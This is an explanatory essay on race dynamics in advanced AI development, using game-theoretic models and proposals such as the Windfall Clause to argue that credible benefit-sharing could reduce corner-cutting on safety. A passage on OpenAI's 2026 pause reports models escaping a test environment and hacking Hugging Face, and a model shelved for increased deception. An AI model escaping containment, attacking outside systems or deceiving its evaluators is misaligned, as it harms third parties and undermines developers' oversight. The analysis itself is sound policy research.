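# Coordination problems in advanced AI development and credible commitments to share its benefits

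## What do AI developers fail to coordinate on, and how could sharing benefits help?

A coordination problem arises when several parties would all prefer the same outcome, but each has an individual incentive to act in a way that prevents it. The development of advanced AI may be such a problem. Companies and states are competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and taking precautions slows them down. If unsafe AI could cause a disaster, all of them might do better by slowing down together, but one that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. One proposed remedy is for the competitors to commit, before anyone has won, to share the gains. Each would then have less to lose if a rival won, and so less reason to cut corners to avoid losing.

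Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that a commercial race to the bottom makes such risks worse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless kept building AI, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused both of "gambling with our lives".

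Hypocrisy and marketing are possible explanations. Amodei's own explanation is that if careful companies abstain, authoritarian powers may end up with the technology. Economic theory offers another, which applies even to a company that cares only about itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In its model, once there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

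A hypothetical example shows why a company might join a race even if it would prefer that nobody raced. Two companies are already racing, with a 30 percent chance of disaster, and a third is deciding whether to join. Every company loses 300 in a disaster, and the winner gains 100 if there is no disaster. If the third company stays out, its expected loss is 90. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 32 percent and its expected loss from disaster rises to 96, but it also has a one-in-three chance of winning if disaster is avoided. That chance is worth about 23, which reduces its expected loss to 73. So it joins, although it would have lost nothing if nobody had raced.

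People in experiments respond to rivals in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which players responded to their opponent's last move and to who was ahead. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they did not have to misjudge the risk to do so.

### What safety costs a developer

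Safety here means work that makes an AI system less likely to do harm: testing it, monitoring it in training, securing the computers it runs on, and holding it back if the tests go badly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that this work takes money and time, that it can mean giving up lucrative products, and that a company may lose the advantages of being first because of the delay.

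OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 provides figures for some of this. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring was adding roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports outside estimates that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI later cancelled the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found more deception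 than in earlier versions. Its main rival launched a new model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

Much of the trade-off is over computing power, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that a company at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety and the rest into serving customers. In Gan's scenario, this company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it halves the share for capability, it takes about 22. These figures are assumptions for a worked example, not data from any company.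 The four-month delay would matter little to a company without rivals, but it could decide who wins a close race.

Companies have selfish reasons to be careful. Customers avoid dangerous products, victims sue and regulators impose fines. Drug makers also hurry to market, but Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns.

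### Who shares the danger and who gets the prize

Besides companies, the parties include states and the public. States can restrain their own developers or urge them on, and they have rivals too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China. An open letter signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, reprinted in full in the commentator Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes both companies and countries as under competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The public has little say over the pace of development and would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else.

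An AI system that escapes control could harm its maker's rivals and people in other countries as well as its maker. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them stand to gain. If three companies have equal stakes, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only a third of the loss that its extra speed risks causing among them. Its two rivals bear the rest, which economists call an externality. Gan's calculations leave out the public's losses, so they understate how much of the danger a company can ignore.

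Describing AI development as a race with a single winner is a simplification. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers often do well by copying the leader, and that AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. The argument for sharing benefits requires only the weaker assumption that coming first is worth much more than coming second.

### Equilibria, sharing and promises

The vocabulary for such situations comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two bakeries on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both close, each earns 10 a week. If only one opens, it draws customers from the other and earns 12, while the closed shop earns 6. If both open, they divide the same trade as before but pay an extra day's wages, so each earns 8.

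A party's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. If the rival closes, a baker's best response is to open, since 12 beats 10. If the rival opens, the best response is still to open, since 8 beats 6. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Here, both shops open in equilibrium, since neither owner would gain by closing alone. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good result. If both shops closed, each owner would earn 10 instead of 8. Askell and colleagues call this kind of situation a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain from cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

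The bakers' customers like fresh bread on Sundays. Competition that tires out sellers is often good for buyers, and antitrust law exists largely to protect such competition. The race to AGI is different if the competitors' behavior could also harm people outside the race.

Now let the bakers agree that whoever opens alone will hand 3 to the other.

| Weekly earnings | Both close | One opens alone | Both open |
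|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 each | 12 for the open shop, 6 for the closed | 8 each |
| Open shop hands over 3 | 10 each | 9 for each | 8 each |

Opening against a closed rival now brings 9 instead of 10, and closing against an open rival brings 9 instead of 8. Closing is now the best response to either choice, so the better outcome is the equilibrium. This is a simple example of benefit-sharing. In AI, benefit-sharing means giving part of the gains to parties who did not win them, as money, access to the systems or resources such as computing power. It does not by itself give those parties a say over the technology. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher who helped design one such scheme, made this distinction in a 2019 talk, saying that the project concerned the benefits of AGI and did not address who should control it.

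The bakers' agreement is weak because the one who opened has 12 in the till on Sunday night, and only a promise obliges that baker to hand over 3 and keep 9. A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect to be kept, because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the person who made it worse off than keeping it. If each baker first leaves 4 with a solicitor, who will give it to the other baker if the 3 isn't paid, then paying is cheaper than cheating and each can trust the other's promise. If the scheme works, both bakers stay closed and neither ever has to pay. A race to AGI, however, may well have a winner even if everyone takes care, and the winner would then have to pay.

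### How the idea developed

Proposals to share the gains from AI began as a matter of fairness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that whoever develops AI far beyond human ability should do so for all of humanity, guided by widely shared ethical ideals. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry traces the later proposal for a pledge to share profits to the same page of the book. Bostrom's case for acting early, according to the online summary *Superintelligence 28*, is that nobody yet knows who will benefit most from cooperation. A speaker quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, similarly said that most people will endorse the principle today, but whoever ends up holding the power may not.

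Another argument for sharing benefits is that people who force a gamble on everyone else owe them a share of the winnings. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* records this claim from a later paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn.

Research on AI races developed alongside this. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, in which competitors give up safety for speed. The Windfall Clause, which came later, is a pledge by AI companies to donate a large part of any profits so extreme that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), presented at a conference in 2020, gave four main reasons for the pledge: to address job losses, reduce inequality, support social stability and strengthen norms of developing AI for good. Making the race safer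 was not among them, although O'Keefe had suggested in the 2019 talk that a pledge might signal that cooperation had more to offer than racing.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the pledge to the race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In the model, sharing narrowed the gap between winner and loser, and competitors took more care. They called it surprising that a proposal aimed at equity had this effect.

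### The argument in four premises

The safety argument for sharing benefits fails if any of its four premises is false, though the fairness argument could still hold without them.

1. **Competition lowers safety.** Companies that care about safety can still spend less on it, or release sooner, than they would without rivals. Askell and colleagues describe how the pressure spreads: a company that cuts its safety work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

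2. **Narrowing the gap between winning and losing weakens that pressure.** A company deciding whether to cut a corner compares first place with second. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, a 10-point better chance of winning is worth 10. If the winner keeps 60 and the loser gets 40, the same improvement is worth only 2, and the added danger of disaster weighs more heavily against it.

3. **The parties prefer a shared, safer outcome to the race.** Whoever wins will give up something it could have kept. To agree beforehand, each party has to expect that a lower risk of disaster, together with some insurance against losing, is worth more to it than the part of the prize it signs away. A clear leader may do that sum differently from a company in the middle of the field, and a state may count things that a company would not.

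4. **Each can believe the others' promises.** The sharing would happen after the race, but it has to change behaviour during it. A company that doubts the winner will pay has no reason to ease off, even if the winner would in fact have paid. The doubt is a reasonable one, since, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company with such a windfall might also have gained the power to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its word.

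## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The two bakers faced a prisoner's dilemma because each did better by opening on Sunday, whatever the other did, though both would have preferred that both stay closed. Many people think the race to AGI has the same structure, and Axios described the debate over slowing down in these terms. Others think a developer would gladly proceed carefully if it could be sure that its rivals would too. Which view is right depends on the payoffs, above all on how much a developer expects to lose in a disaster. The answer affects what a promise to share the benefits of AGI would have to achieve.

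### One race, two sets of payoffs

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or to rush. A developer that rushes alone always wins. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A careful winner does no harm, but a winner that rushed causes a disaster 30 percent of the time, and then nobody gets the prize.

| Expected payoffs | Both careful | One rushes | Both rush |
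|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster counts as 0 | 50 each | 70 for the rusher, 0 for the careful one | 35 each |
| Disaster counts as −100 for both | 50 each | 40 for the rusher, −30 for the careful one | 5 each |

If a disaster only destroys the prize, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Rushing gives it an expected 70 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 35 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers rush and expect 35, when both could have expected 50 by being careful.

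Now suppose a disaster also lowers each developer's payoff by 100, whoever caused it. Against a careful rival, rushing brings 40 and being careful brings 50, so a developer does better to be careful. Against a rival that rushes, rushing is still better, since it brings 5 and being careful brings −30. The game now has two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both rushing. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to chase rabbits should chase rabbits too. Some authors prefer the name trust dilemma.

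The switch comes when the loss from a disaster reaches about 67, or two-thirds of the prize. A company that sees bankruptcy as the worst a disaster could do to it may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the public would suffer far more. The researcher Katja Grace argued similarly in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal.

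The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, convincing a developer that its rival will be careful doesn't help, because the developer would then rush for an expected payoff of 70. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with fines, legal liability or a binding promise to hand over part of the prize. In the stag hunt, a developer that is confident enough that its rival will be careful doesn't want to cheat, so the remedy is assurance, such as inspections or a record of kept promises.

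A developer may need a lot of assurance that its rival will be careful before it chooses to be careful too. With the payoffs above, a developer that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to be careful expects 26 from being careful and 29.5 from rushing, so it rushes. It has to be about 78 percent confident in its rival before being careful is the better choice. If each side's loss from a disaster were 300 instead of 100, one-third confidence would be enough. Two developers could agree on every figure in the table, both prefer to be careful, and still race because neither trusts the other enough.

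### Where researchers disagree

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as one that can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt between distrustful players, and they do not commit to either game. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a larger loss if everyone defects. They also point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. A policymaker who is unsure which game the developers are playing therefore has a reason to change the payoffs as well as build trust.

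*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability x, below one-half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

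Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24, and the countries can sustain restraint only if acceleration would cost each of them more than 24. Giving the loser a better deal would reduce A − B, so a smaller cost would be enough to make restraint stable.

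Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because once one country accelerates, both face c whether or not the other accelerates too. This assumes that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, as does the example with two developers. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the second country added to the danger. Restraint could then be worthwhile even if the other country was accelerating.

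They also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries then collect some interim return on their investment. If C is the return to each when both show restraint and F is the return to one that accelerates alone, restraint is an equilibrium when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the gain of 24 from before and a cost of 10, the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint can last if its payoff per round is about 1.6 higher than that of accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the payoff has to be 14 higher. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, because a faster developer will often also earn more before AGI arrives. The threat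 of retaliation helps. If each country will accelerate forever once the other has done so, and AGI is still far off, it is enough for mutual restraint to yield more than mutual acceleration in the meantime. This threat only works if each country can detect when the other accelerates.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue firmly that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They start from the belief among supporters of racing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would mean losing control of something stronger than any army, and the few people in charge of it could overpower the democracy it was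 supposed to defend. A state that cares most about its survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should hold back if it believes the other side will too.

They doubt that any promise between states could bind when survival is at stake, and put their hopes in verification, which shows each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Verification need not be perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0 (their table reverses these two payoffs). A state then does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 percent confident that its rival will too.

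The low figure comes from assuming that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. This assumption is plausible for a state that wants security above all, but less so for one that wants to dominate. It is also hard to apply to companies, which don't face military attack from their rivals and can make a fortune from coming first without any military advantage. Companies may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their governments are not.

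*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for when a company or state would be better off if nobody built AI than if it built alone. If doom would be d times as bad as victory would be good, building alone stops being attractive once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + d). That threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more. By their own figures, then, an agreement not to build should be possible.

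But an agreement is only barely possible at the crossover, because a developer would have to be certain that its rival would comply. In the essay's model, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer needs about 81 percent confidence in its rival before it pauses at a 12 percent risk of doom, and 44 percent at a 20 percent risk. The essay is right that the fear of losing to a rival cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since that fear doesn't affect what a developer does when its rival pauses. But the fear does raise the confidence needed. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20 percent risk would rise from 44 to 62 percent.

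Decision-makers may not consider doom so much worse than victory, either. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a person in power might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sees less of a dilemma. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, he argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and that Meta delayed its Muse AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. If safety always served a company's own interest, companies would not need to coordinate on it. But one delayed product is weak evidence for that, because a company might delay an embarrassing product and still refuse to give up its place in the race to AGI.

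### When a pause would serve a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to map these possibilities. It examines when stopping the development of superintelligence would be in a state's own interest, and concludes that such conditions may be closer than people commonly assume. Two of the seven researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

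Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a safe victory is worth 1. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's advantage in things like computing power, research and national wealth.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control (C)** is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, compared with how good a safe victory would be. It can be more than 1.
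- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** determines how reliably a lead turns into a victory. When it is low, even a small lead is nearly decisive.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They base this number on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. But these are estimates of how likely AI is to turn out badly, not of how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, which the model treats as completely safe.

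The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so damaging that both pause. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state races for a chance to overtake it.

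The formulas in the paper's appendix allow a calculation of how bad losing control has to be. These are the results for two evenly matched states:

| Setting | C above which a mutual pause is stable | C above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
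| Loser keeps something (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above that they both pause. If the loser can expect a payoff of 0.3 instead of nothing, a mutual pause becomes stable at 0.8 rather than 1.6. This is encouraging for benefit-sharing, because a pledge to share would make losing less bad in much the same way. But the states would still need to trust each other, because a state that expected its rival to race would race too unless losing control were almost six times as bad as victory is good.

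The incentives change when one state has a large lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as victory is good. In the winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The trailing state races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Reassurance wouldn't change its choice, since it already knows that the leader will pause. To pause as well, it would need a better outcome if it lost, or a penalty for racing.

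The model favors a pause by assuming that if two states pause, one of them still eventually wins the race to superintelligence, without any risk. A real moratorium might never produce that reward. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as covering doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and σ only affects who. And the assumed 15 percent determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. A higher figure makes racing more dangerous, which makes an agreement more attractive but also makes being cheated worse. At 30 percent, a mutual pause between evenly matched states would be stable from a cost of about 0.6 instead of 1.6, but a state would pause against a racing rival only if the cost were above 21 instead of 8.9.

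In the model, leaders' choices depend on how bad they believe losing control of AI would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this concern is rising, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that governments then founded. Donald Trump's position in 2026 is evidence against this. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", and according to The Indian Express he has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". If he means this, he expects almost no harm from losing control, and a leader with that belief races in the model however worried researchers are.

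### More players, more choices and more time

Most of these models have two players, which makes cooperation look easier than it is. Adding a third developer to the stag hunt at the start of this section, with everything else unchanged, once again makes rushing the best choice whatever the others do. If all three are careful, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and expects 33, but a lone rusher still expects 40. If all three rush, each expects to lose about 7. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found the same pattern, with firms racing even though racing has negative expected value. Each developer's loss from a disaster would have to exceed 122, instead of 67, for the game to become a stag hunt again.

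A choice between careful and rushed development is also too simple, because safety comes in degrees, and in some race models developers can choose any level of it. Askell and colleagues add that a company may neglect safety without having decided to, and that its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has broken an agreement. This ambiguity is especially harmful in a stag hunt, where one side's mistaken suspicion is enough to start a race. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a third option, continuing with more attention to safety, might be rational in a narrow range of conditions. This option is closer than a moratorium to what Amodei has proposed.

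Developers also choose when to act. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players each decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The first to deploy gets nearly all the economic benefit if its system does what people want, but a misaligned system causes a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose the benefit and the loss are both 100, and more time would raise the chance of an aligned system from 70 to 90 percent. Waiting would raise the first deployer's expected payoff from 40 to 80, but only if its rival waited too. Two developers might therefore keep an agreement for years and break it in the last few months, when more safety work would add little and each fears that the other is about to deploy. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to break down this way.

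Finally, real people may not weigh risks the way players in the models do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on a game that 338 people played in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a limit that varied between groups. Players whose risk could reach 90 percent were no more careful than those whose risk could reach 60 percent. Their opponent's previous move predicted their behavior much better. This resembles a stag hunt, in which players respond in kind, and it suggests that warning developers of higher risks may make them less cautious than showing them a careful rival would. The evidence is indirect, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hit everyone. The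 finding about opponents also came from an exploratory analysis, after the original hypotheses had failed.

### The case for racing

Someone can support racing even if they think the AI race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt, too, rushing is the best response to a rival that will probably rush. They can accept that mutual restraint would be best and argue that nobody can ever be sure enough that a rival will hold back.

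*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two opponents of slowing down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realize that a delay of months could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out of a treaty and would expect the same of its rival. Hunter Ash thinks nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent, because a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve, ready to retaliate, but cannot respond to a rival's finished AGI by starting to build its own.

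Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example of how a sensible government could end up doing it. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, building halves the danger, so a government that takes the risk of human extinction entirely seriously could still choose to build.

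The fullest statement of the case for racing comes from two other critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. On their account, supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters can add that delay could also do harm, because AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer. Slowing down AI could slow down safety research too, since researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them and could use them as assistants. And if AI takes over AI research, progress could become so fast that a small lead grows into a decisive one.

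Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1, because of the danger, and of racing alone to 3, because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers before it achieved dominance. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. To make restraint the better choice against a restrained rival, they would have to lower the value of racing alone slightly further. One reason they suggest for doing so is that extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination.

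A better reply to the claim that the rival will race anyway is that the rival's choice is not fixed, because a country that races gives the other side a reason to race as well. In the American example, the 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence would depend partly on what the United States did. If American restraint, backed by inspections or an attractive offer, lowered that chance below 10 percent, holding back would be the safer choice.

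The case for racing is strongest when a rival could finish a secret project before anyone noticed. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centers that satellites can see. But they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. Inspectors would then have less to look for, and an agreement would have to rely more on ensuring that a cheater wouldn't benefit from winning.

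## How much risk does competition add?

Because safety comes in degrees, competition might make AI slightly or much more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman tried to estimate the added danger with a model in which each competitor chooses its own level of safety. Most later work on AI races builds on the paper or criticizes it.

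### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c, which represents its skill and resources, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

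For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that takes full precautions scores 0.5. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 that takes half the precautions and scores 0.7, and the world then faces a 50 percent chance of disaster. Because full precautions lower a team's score by one point, the main factor deciding the race shifts from skimping on precautions to skill as μ grows.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A company can have an enmity of 1 without being hostile, if it would get nothing from a rival's success. If the probability of avoiding disaster is s, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

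Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the most capable team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

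With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as from losing. The chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, expected safety when e is no larger than μ is

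μ/(e(n + 1)) × [1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n + 1)].

The chance of disaster is 1 minus this. If μ is 2 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 22.9 percent. Raising enmity to 1 increases it to 41.7 percent. With five teams and enmity still at 0.5, it is 45.2 percent, because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams on their own. The average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

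Cutting corners does not change who wins, because the most capable team would still come first if every team took full precautions. In that case, two teams with an enmity of 1 would each expect a payoff of 0.5, but they expect only 0.29 when they race.

In this model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety, so competition causes all of the danger. This result follows from the assumption that the only drawback of safety is slower development. Real precautions also cost money, and even a monopolist might not know how to make its AI safe. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing one race with another, but not as forecasts.

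### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Armstrong and his co-authors also considered the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

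If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of c/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams then take the most risk. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
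| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Risk rises with knowledge in every row. A team that knows its rival is just behind can be sure that a small cut in safety would change the result, while a team that knows nothing has no reason to think so.

But knowing a rival's capability can also lower the risk. If μ is 1 instead of 2, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 55.6 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 41.7 percent when each also knows its rival's. Low capabilities are common in such a race, and a weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts corners in case the two are close. It would not do so if it knew they were far apart.

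Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the danger of openness depends on the original model's extreme assumption that the tiniest lead guarantees victory. In their model, a lead only improves a team's odds, which is more realistic when luck and unpredictable breakthroughs matter. Revealing capabilities then calms teams that turn out to be far apart and provokes those that are close. When small leads are very decisive, the provocation matters more, and publishing every team's capability is more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. Publication is often safer when small leads are less decisive, because the calming effect then matters more.

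Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the losers' safety matters more, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions. Each team also has less reason to be careful if the outcome depends on other teams' care as well as its own.

Telling rivals about one's progress is different from sharing the research itself. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that was best for them jointly. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, so some of the incentive to race would remain.

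### How many competitors are too many?

Going from two teams to five nearly doubled the risk in the first model. In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the number of companies matters because each must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

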